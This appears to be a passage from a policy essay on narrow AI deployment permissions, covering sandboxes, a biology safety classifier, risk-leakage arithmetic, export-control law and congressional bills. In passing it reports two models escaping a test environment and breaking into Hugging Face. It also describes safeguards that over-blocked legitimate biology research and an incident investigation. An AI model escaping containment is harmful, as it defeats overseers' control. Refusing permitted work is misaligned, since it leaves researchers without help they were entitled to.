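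Later work found wider commercial benefits. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to patent inventions. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after a start-up joined a sandbox, more firms entered its industry and other start-ups in that industry raised more money.

All of these studies measure business success rather than harm. Sandboxes may well have prevented harm by catching bad products early, but we can't tell from these studies, because a firm can raise 15% more capital and still sell a product that loses its customers' savings. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues thought it too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, and five years later Ahern still found little empirical research on whether sandboxes work.

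### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. The sandboxes are mostly for companies preparing "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than for frontier models. Participation is voluntary, and the core service is free for small firms. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a participant gets guidance from the regulator and a report it can later use as evidence in an audit.

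It is less clear whether a participant also gets permission to do anything otherwise forbidden. Ahern writes that the sandboxes can't relax legal rules, but Buscemi and colleagues think regulators may grant temporary exceptions, such as from some documentation duties. If Ahern is right, a participant gets mostly advice.

Ahern also doubts that companies will want to join. They would have to show a regulator confidential information without gaining a legal presumption that their product complies with the Act, which they can get by following official technical standards instead. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time for each firm they help, and some countries may lack the expertise. If national sandboxes interpret the Act differently, firms may also choose the most lenient one.

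The EU has moved the deadline for countries to open their sandboxes from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day would therefore leave firms four months to test before the rules bind them, which is shorter than one of the UK's six-month rounds.

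EU institutions are still adding to the plan. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, can now run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. In September 2026 the European Commission also proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

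The most serious problem for the learning argument may be technical. Buscemi and colleagues report that methods for assessing AI systems are fragmented, that tests lack common standards, and that developers and regulators have poor channels for feedback. Two regulators could examine similar systems and produce results that nobody can compare. The FDA can learn from thousands of trials partly because their sponsors report similar information in similar ways.

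### Fable 5's biology classifier

The clearest AI example of starting narrow and widening later came from a company acting on its own. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Because dangerous and legitimate requests can look alike, the company deliberately set the classifier to block many harmless questions as well.

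pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from researchers when Anthropic launched a model it was promoting for drug discovery. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic argued in its defense that the alternative would have been to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

It introduced that filter on August 7. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, the change cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company gave the same percentage when it launched Fable 5.1 in September, possibly counting this change. People could ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but the classifier still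 blocked professional research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic has begun to open those areas to vetted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser safeguards, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest restricted model as available to vetted organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Until that route opened, scientists outside the company were at a real disadvantage. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents early drug-development work that Anthropic did partly with a Mythos model while it blocked life-science research in its most capable model for customers.

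As in the drug phases, use widened after further work. But a drug sponsor widens a trial because earlier patients tolerated the drug, whereas Anthropic widened use after it became better at telling harmless biology questions from dangerous ones. It did not report that the questions had turned out less dangerous than it feared. It also published the fall in blocked questions without saying how many dangerous ones the new classifier misses, which is the figure a safety regulator would want most.

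Anthropic both requested the change and reviewed it, and its announcement mentions no review by a regulator. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of how Anthropic judged that later model's chemical and biological risks, describes the same gap. Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version to test for other dangers, but had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

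### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

Drug trials work because patients in a trial are reasonably similar to the patients who will take the drug later. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, a statistician can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people like them will have that side effect. The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of people observed.

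With a frontier model, the main worry is a rare malicious user, and vetting is meant to keep that person out. Suppose that one member of the public in a million would use a model to attempt a biological attack, and that 20,000 people at approved organizations have access. Even if those people were no more trustworthy than the public, the chance that the group included at least one attacker would be only about 2%, and vetting should lower it further. A clean record would therefore be almost certain, so it provides very little evidence about what would happen after a public release.

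Drug trials also miss very rare side effects, but a side effect harms the person who took the drug. For a drug, *h* in the earlier arithmetic is at most one life per patient, so capping *N* also caps the total damage. With a frontier model, *h* could be thousands of lives.

A drug trial also has an endpoint, a result chosen in advance to determine whether the drug worked. None of the published terms for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 specified what finding would justify a wider release. A drug's chemistry stays the same from one patient to the next, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months. Unlike a drug's side effects, attackers also adapt to precautions and look for ways around a classifier.

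Regulators can still learn a lot from a limited release about problems that don't depend on malicious users. Ordinary customers can reveal that a classifier blocks too much. Skilled testers who don't want to hurt anyone can try to defeat the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But they have to test the version the public will get. The partners using Mythos 5 had access to it with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so their experience could show little about whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold.

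This suggests that, for the most dangerous uses, a narrow permission mainly provides time for deliberate testing. Those tests are closer to the animal studies that precede a drug trial than to the trial itself. CAISI's work during the GPT-5.6 preview fits that description, and it depended more on access to the model than on having 20 companies use it.

These objections weaken the claim about defenders least, because it doesn't depend on anyone learning from a sample. When a Project Glasswing partner finds and repairs a flaw in widely used software, the repair works against attackers using any model, including models that no permission covers. The advantage is smaller in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch. In both fields, the advantage lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.

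## The case that narrow permissions move risk elsewhere

A cap on a service does not reduce demand for it. People excluded by a narrow permission may switch to a similar product from a provider with looser checks, where the regulator can no longer see what they do. Critics of narrow permissions conclude that a cap can increase total risk even while everything the regulator measures is improving.

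In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart described how a rule that constrains firms puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside it, so that business flows to the outsiders. Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, distinguish the border between regulated and less regulated firms from the border between countries. Business can cross both, and both matter for AI, because an American company without access to a restricted model can download an open-weight one, and a foreign company can buy from a Chinese provider.

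*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies the argument to AI and emphasizes the loss of oversight. Free tools now run compressed models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies cannot monitor them. A customer who switches to downloaded weights leaves no record like the traffic that Anthropic kept for Fable 5. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey as evidence that demand survives a ban. Of the 302 cybersecurity leaders surveyed, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Suspicion alone was enough to count towards the 69%, which is a low bar, and the survey concerned employers' bans rather than governments'.

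Gomes expects less displacement where people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud service. A narrow permission provides one for listed organizations but works like a ban for everyone else.

### Dean Ball's economic argument

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, made an economic case against tight limits in late June 2026, when only about 20 companies had access to GPT-5.6. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that a developer spends an enormous sum to train a frontier model and recovers much of it in the first few months of broad release. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves the developer less time to earn its money back.

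Fable 5's first weeks show how short that time can be. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model 37 days after Fable 5's launch, and Fable 5 had been off the market for 19 of those days. Anthropic probably lost much less than half of its early revenue, since customers could still pay for its older models. K3 beat Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), but Fable 5 stayed ahead on a broader index reported in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

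Companies are also building data centers assuming they can sell AI to most of the world. Ball argued that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve 100 companies chosen by the government. He thought that if investors stopped expecting worldwide demand, the damage could spread to the nuclear, natural gas and battery projects that rely on AI companies as customers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on global adoption.

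But data centers that lose American customers might not stand empty. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the same infrastructure can run Chinese models. That would soften the loss for data center owners but also make displacement easier.

Ball thought wide use was necessary for safety too. Developers learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use their models, and he thought Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's restrictive safeguards quickly if the model had stayed public. He also argued that society finds out what a general-purpose technology is good for by using it. Limiting access to a list of established institutions leaves out new organizations that might find better uses, and it gives more power to groups that already have a lot.

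If Ball is right about revenue, restricting a developer can improve the substitutes for its models. The developer has less to spend on its next model, while its unrestricted competitors keep growing. But the 2026 limits were too short to test this. Ball expected the government to refuse every broad release until it had a safety standard, yet Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both public within about two weeks, and the government had published no standard. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the outcome. He did not oppose oversight, and proposed that independent auditors check the developers.

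Competition shortens the period of high profits even without a restriction. In July, Ball wrote that open-weight models discourage investment in AI. Stout (2026) replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still want to pay for the best models, and that if customers switch, the best models were not worth their price. Both can be right, because a developer can keep its best customers and still have to charge them less.

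### A simple model of leakage

The earlier leakage test considered only the users whom a cap turns away. A fuller formula also counts the activity that the permission still allows. It has four quantities:

- *p* is the share of the original activity that the permission still allows (in the earlier arithmetic, *p* was a chance of harm).
- *a* is the risk per unit of permitted activity, relative to the unrestricted product.
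- *b* is the risk per unit of activity on the substitute, also relative to the unrestricted product.
- *L* is again the leakage rate.

Total risk afterward, as a share of total risk before, is:

*p*·*a* + *L*·(1 − *p*)·*b*

Suppose a permission allows a tenth of the activity (*p* = 0.1), its conditions halve the risk of that activity (*a* = 0.5), and the substitute is twice as risky as the original product (*b* = 2). A substitute could be twice as risky if it were half as useful to an attacker but four times as likely to answer a dangerous request.

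| Leakage rate | Risk from permitted use | Risk from substitutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.62 | 1.67 |

The permission reduces total risk by 35% if a third of the excluded activity continues elsewhere, but raises it by 67% if nine-tenths continues. The break-even leakage rate is (1 − *p*·*a*) / ((1 − *p*)·*b*), or about 0.53. A regulator that monitors only the permission holder sees a risk of 0.05 in every row, so it can't tell from its own data which row applies.

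The formula can also show when a cap is too tight. Admitting one more unit of activity adds *a* to total risk and removes *L*·*b*, so it lowers the total whenever *a* is smaller than *L*·*b*, which in this example means at any leakage rate above one quarter. At a leakage rate of one-third, raising the permitted share from a tenth to a half would lower the total from 0.65 to 0.58 if *a* stayed at 0.5. In practice *a* would probably rise, because a developer can vet 100 institutions more carefully than it can vet half the market.

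These numbers are illustrative. Measured leakage in other industries and usage data for AI models are better guides to the real ones. Economists have studied the same trade-off in banking, where regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with their owners' money. A stricter requirement makes banks safer but also encourages the growth of "shadow banks", which are lenders outside the rules.

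Xie (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations*, reviews three models of this problem. In one, by Guillaume Plantin, banks pass risk to money market funds, where the regulator can't observe it. According to the abstract of Plantin's *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital regulation*, tightening capital requirements may increase total risk, and relaxing them may be the best policy. In another, by Martinez-Miera and Repullo, loans that stay with banks become safer and loans that move become riskier, so overall risk could rise or fall.

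Begenau and Landvoigt fitted their model to data and found that a stricter requirement made shadow banks larger and more likely to default, but that the gain from safer banks outweighed this. The best requirement in their model was 16%, compared with a baseline of 10%.

A rule can therefore work despite some leakage. But banking rules leave most lending with regulated banks, while a narrow permission deliberately excludes most users. Its results therefore depend much more on what the excluded users do.

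### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies one leakage rate to all users, but dangerous users may be more determined to find a substitute. Suppose 1% of users pose all the risk, and nine-tenths of them switch, while only a third of other users do. A survey of all users would show a leakage rate of about 34%, which gives a total risk of 0.66 in the earlier example. The true figure would be 1.67, because only switching by dangerous users affects the risk.

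Some attackers may not need to switch models, because hackers already tend to use open-source ones, according to Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026). A cap on a hosted model would do little to stop these attackers and may mostly affect the people defending against them.

The formula also leaves out uses that reduce risk. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that in June nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift its controls on Anthropic's models because the controls had taken the best tools away from defenders. Defenders without such a tool may switch to another model, as a case in July showed. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial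 for American AI leadership*, Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to help investigate, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Safeguards rather than a cap on users caused this switch, which reduced risk by letting Hugging Face study the attack.

The result is very different when the substitute is weaker. If the substitute carries half the risk of the original (*b* = 0.5), the permission in the example still cuts total risk by half, even when every excluded user switches to it. Whatever the leakage rate, total risk in the example can rise only if *b* is above about 1.06.

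There is some evidence that open-weight models were weaker than closed ones in mid-2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model must carry out a full hacking operation on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model seven months older. The institute had not yet tested Kimi K3. A weaker model can still be riskier if its users can remove its safeguards.

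The restriction can also change both *b* and *L*. Stout cites a study of a 2007 US export rule aimed at China, which found that the rule at first reduced imports of the targeted goods but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. A restriction might instead keep substitutes weaker by making the original harder to copy. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a vetted customer list would make such collection harder.

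The White House said in July that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, training it on Fable's answers. Distillation probably doesn't explain most of K3's ability, because Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days when K3 came out. Ball and Interconnects also doubted that it was the main reason.

China's own policy could reduce leakage. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI the day after K3's release, but in the same speech called for laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI secure.

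Finally, the formula compares two fixed situations, so it leaves out the value a delay can have even if every user eventually switches. In July, Interconnects put the gap between the best closed and open models at three to five months and called it a natural buffer against risk. Defenders can use that time to repair software. The same article warns that even nine months is short, and that heavy restrictions on open models could persuade people they no longer need to prepare.

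### The race argument and its critics

Some people apply the displacement argument to countries. If one country restricts its AI companies, they say, development and customers will move to a rival country, and other governments will loosen their rules to attract them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told Axios in July that the US would win the AI race unless it turned to "bureaucratic controls". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June limits could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. Smaller countries may have more to lose. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says the UK's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight".

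Evidence from older industries gives this argument little support. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labor rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. A regulatory race requires firms to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. The survey found that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". That finding is less reassuring about leakage, because AI users can switch to a foreign model without any company moving.

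*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) challenges the race argument's assumptions that a lead in AI will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the resulting lead makes a country safer. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so giving up safeguards produces only a brief lead. But the narrow gap also supports the argument that restrictions move risk elsewhere, since a close competitor makes a good substitute. His claim that good rules can help innovation relies heavily on research about environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

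The main reply to the displacement argument is that people can use it against any rule. Among Abiri's examples, OpenAI invoked foreign competition to oppose state AI laws, and Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. People also apply the argument selectively. According to Bracy, Sacks had supported the June action against Anthropic, even though it made an American model unavailable worldwide.

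Policymakers have good reason to distrust a general warning about displacement, but some rules do push users away. A useful warning identifies the substitute, who would switch to it, how dangerous it is and how soon it will be available. The answers depend on the rule. Customers have almost no reason to leave because a developer is required to protect its weights from theft, but they have a strong reason if a cap excludes nine-tenths of them when a free model is nearly as good.

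In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue that cutting off foreign users drives them to Chinese and open models, but that the US can regulate AI at home without losing the race. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Chinese companies stayed competitive anyway. The main difference from a lasting cap is that their customers could still use the models after the review.

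Supporters of regulation also take displacement seriously. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) accepts that uneven rules create havens and that strict ones can push work underground. It recommends limiting the rules to frontier projects and major computing providers, offering regulatory sandboxes, and getting the US, the EU and a third major jurisdiction to agree on basic standards. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, an agreement without China would not cover the main substitute.

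## The case for general rules over case-by-case permission

Some critics of the 2026 permissions worry more about how officials decide whom to exclude than about where excluded users go. An official who can approve one company and refuse another can do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and if the standards are secret, outsiders can't tell. These critics want Congress to replace individual decisions with a general rule that sets published standards for every developer of comparable models and lets a court hear complaints about how officials apply them.

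### The objection to discretion

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress accepts that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that nothing would have stopped an illegitimate one. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release. These examples are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make real ones hard to discover.

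Executive Order 14409 leaves plenty of room for such choices. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines "trusted partner", and that a developer and the government could restrict a model to such partners indefinitely. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The article argues that large companies may like this arrangement, because a firm with good access to the White House can help write the rules and keep out smaller competitors. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners and urged companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming one.

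Events since then only partly fit this theory. The government's first limits applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest insiders, and both objected. Smaller firms were hurt too, but mostly as customers who lost a product.

The suspicion of retaliation is better supported, because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those cases concerned the Pentagon rather than the Commerce Department. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, without any comparable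 feud, so retaliation can't fully explain the government's caution.

A published standard would have let outsiders check whether Fable 5 failed a test that other public models passed. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government would essentially stop all new frontier releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

The Commerce Department could have removed some of the doubt without new legislation. It regularly sends is-informed letters to chip exporters about particular customers, often before it issues a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented and suggested that the department publish guidance on the threat, what a company must do to fix it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. The American Action Forum, a policy group, warned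 that governments and developers face uncertainty without a clear statute.

### What officials could reply

Officials have mostly defended the June order by citing their legal powers and their own evaluation of the risk. A stronger practical argument would be that companies can release dangerous models faster than agencies can write rules. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch. An agency writing an ordinary regulation usually has to publish a proposal, then collect and answer comments, which takes months at best. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in less than three months. A rule also has to describe the danger in advance, and officials may not know what to look for until they have seen the model.

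Secrecy can be reasonable too. The executive order classifies the process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the government published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do well on them without making it safer, and attackers could learn which methods the government considers most dangerous.

But these arguments justify much less discretion than officials had in June. Congress can let an agency issue an order immediately and require it to defend that order in court soon afterward. An agency can keep its test questions secret while publishing the kinds of danger it tests for, the result that counts as a failure and the maximum length of a review. The FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone, but it does so under published rules.

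Anthropic takes a similar position. It said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order against the company did not fit that description.

### Is using a model an export?

The June 12 letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control what US companies may send abroad. If using a hosted model doesn't count as receiving an export, the Commerce Department had no authority over most of the activity it stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as an unprecedented use of laws on transferring sensitive technology to control the mere use of a model.

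A deemed export occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national within the United States. The regulations treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Ohio shows a French colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to France.

The dispute is mostly about the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a chatbot isn't a release, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the department's export bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release, since it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

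Commerce could answer that access does gradually reveal the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. The department could support this argument by citing Anthropic's own repeated warnings about distillation.

The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version of it called object code, which people can barely read. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly work backward from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer one. The analogy is good but doesn't settle the matter, because the drafters explicitly excluded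 object code and had no reason to think about distillation.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a theory that avoids the problem. An answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter required a license for the two models and did not mention individual answers or name any controlled item that those answers might help someone build.

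The letter's scope was another weakness. One of the regulations it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The department had a stronger case for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

Other powers don't fit much better. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its public list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the department rescinded in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions already reach some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

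Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, filed a complaint on June 23 asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. It also signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claims the government exceeded its powers under the export-control law. That law exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

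The Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement a week later, and it is unclear what happened to the case after that. The government could have asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot, since there was no longer an order to vacate. Legion could have replied that the department had expressly kept the option to restore the restrictions.

### Constitutional limits on a licensing law

Just Security's article on the executive order says the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory license without relying on an existing statute, and the order relied on none. Congress could provide the authority in a new statute, but that statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

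A law that requires permission before someone publishes is a "prior restraint", and US courts are especially suspicious of such laws. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require a license to show a film only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a showing and carried the burden of proof. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

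How far these precedents cover AI models is unsettled. A developer that posts its weights publicly looks more like a publisher than a company that rents access to a hosted service does. The government would argue that it is regulating what the software can do, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, rather than any idea the software expresses. That argument would be most convincing for a law that limits reviewers to tests of dangerous abilities. It would be much weaker if officials could also consider a model's political answers, as Conner fears.

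### Three bills in Congress

Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were still before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had helped persuade her. Her revised version would not override state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. It has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations to check developers' models and practices.

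Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such bodies but requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

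The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties, "targeted emergency authority" and due process. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability doesn't require an official to choose who may deploy a model, but it usually takes effect only after someone has been hurt.

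| Proposal | Who evaluates | What triggers review | Can the government block a model? | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Developing advanced AI | Yes | Ordinary court review, unless the law limits it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A planned release | Yes, by refusing approval | Ordinary court review, unless the law limits it |
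| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators | Internal use or release | Yes | Sponsors promise due process |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Regular risk reports and major releases | Yes, for listed violations | Several options, including a court decision before any penalty |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Evaluators that can certify themselves | Catastrophic risk | Only with a court order | The company argues its case before the court rules |
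| OpenAI's June blueprint | Evaluators and third-party auditors | Severe risk | It proposes a procurement gate | Depends on the law Congress writes |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | The companies' voluntary commitment | No | No government decision to appeal |

A general law can still leave officials a lot of discretion. FRONTIER, for example, would let the government block dangerous models without setting binding standards for safe ones, so officials' discretion would depend on how the law defines danger. The July text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The risk also had to be "foreseeable and material", a less precise test than the numerical thresholds, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether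 a particular model met it.

A narrower bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. That supports creating a clearer emergency power, but requiring companies to have a shutdown switch doesn't settle when the government may order them to use it.

### Anthropic's two proposals

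In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) offered Congress several ways to block dangerous models. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

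Under one option, the regulator could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would have ruled out the June 12 letter as officials later described it, because the Commerce Department said it had acted on the government's own evaluation. Another option would let the regulator impose a temporary restriction in an emergency that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set time. This would address the argument about speed better than a complete ban on independent action.

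The draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the fall was stricter toward the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

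The draft also overrode state frontier-AI laws and did not let the department set safety standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting itself after June. Its draft would have prevented a repeat of the shutdown, but it could also have delayed stopping a truly dangerous model. *Freedman* gives some support to requiring the government to go to court first, but that case was about films, and a court would probably give the government more leeway where a delay could cost lives.

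### Who checks the evaluators

Most of these proposals move part of the decision from officials to outside evaluators. That reduces the risk of political favoritism, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To address this problem, Anthropic's June framework had suggested pooled funding and government ratings, with highly rated evaluators randomly assigned to developers. The October draft instead let evaluators certify themselves.

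OpenAI's June blueprint also relies on outside audits, and in September the company backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for them (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint's most important requirements, including its audits and severe-risk evaluations, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic admits that there is no mature field of independent evaluators. Without agreed methods, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so the result could depend on which auditor was chosen.

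Government experts could check the auditors' work. According to the Cato Institute, the June discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have funded CAISI to evaluate models and safety claims itself. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition went further and called for the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

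The voluntary White House accord of September 29 will test outside auditing before any of these bills can. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The accord gives those auditors no legal power to stop a release, so their influence will depend on what they publish and whether officials act on it.

### Where narrow permissions would remain

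Several of these general rules would keep narrow permissions in some form. MONITOR would do so most directly, since an agency that must approve each release could approve one only for certain users or purposes. Anthropic's framework would let the government restrict access to a deployed model in extreme cases. It also sets security requirements for outside parties that use versions with fewer safeguards, so programs like Project Glasswing could continue. Just Security's article argues that OpenAI's proposals also imply a network of government-approved partners.

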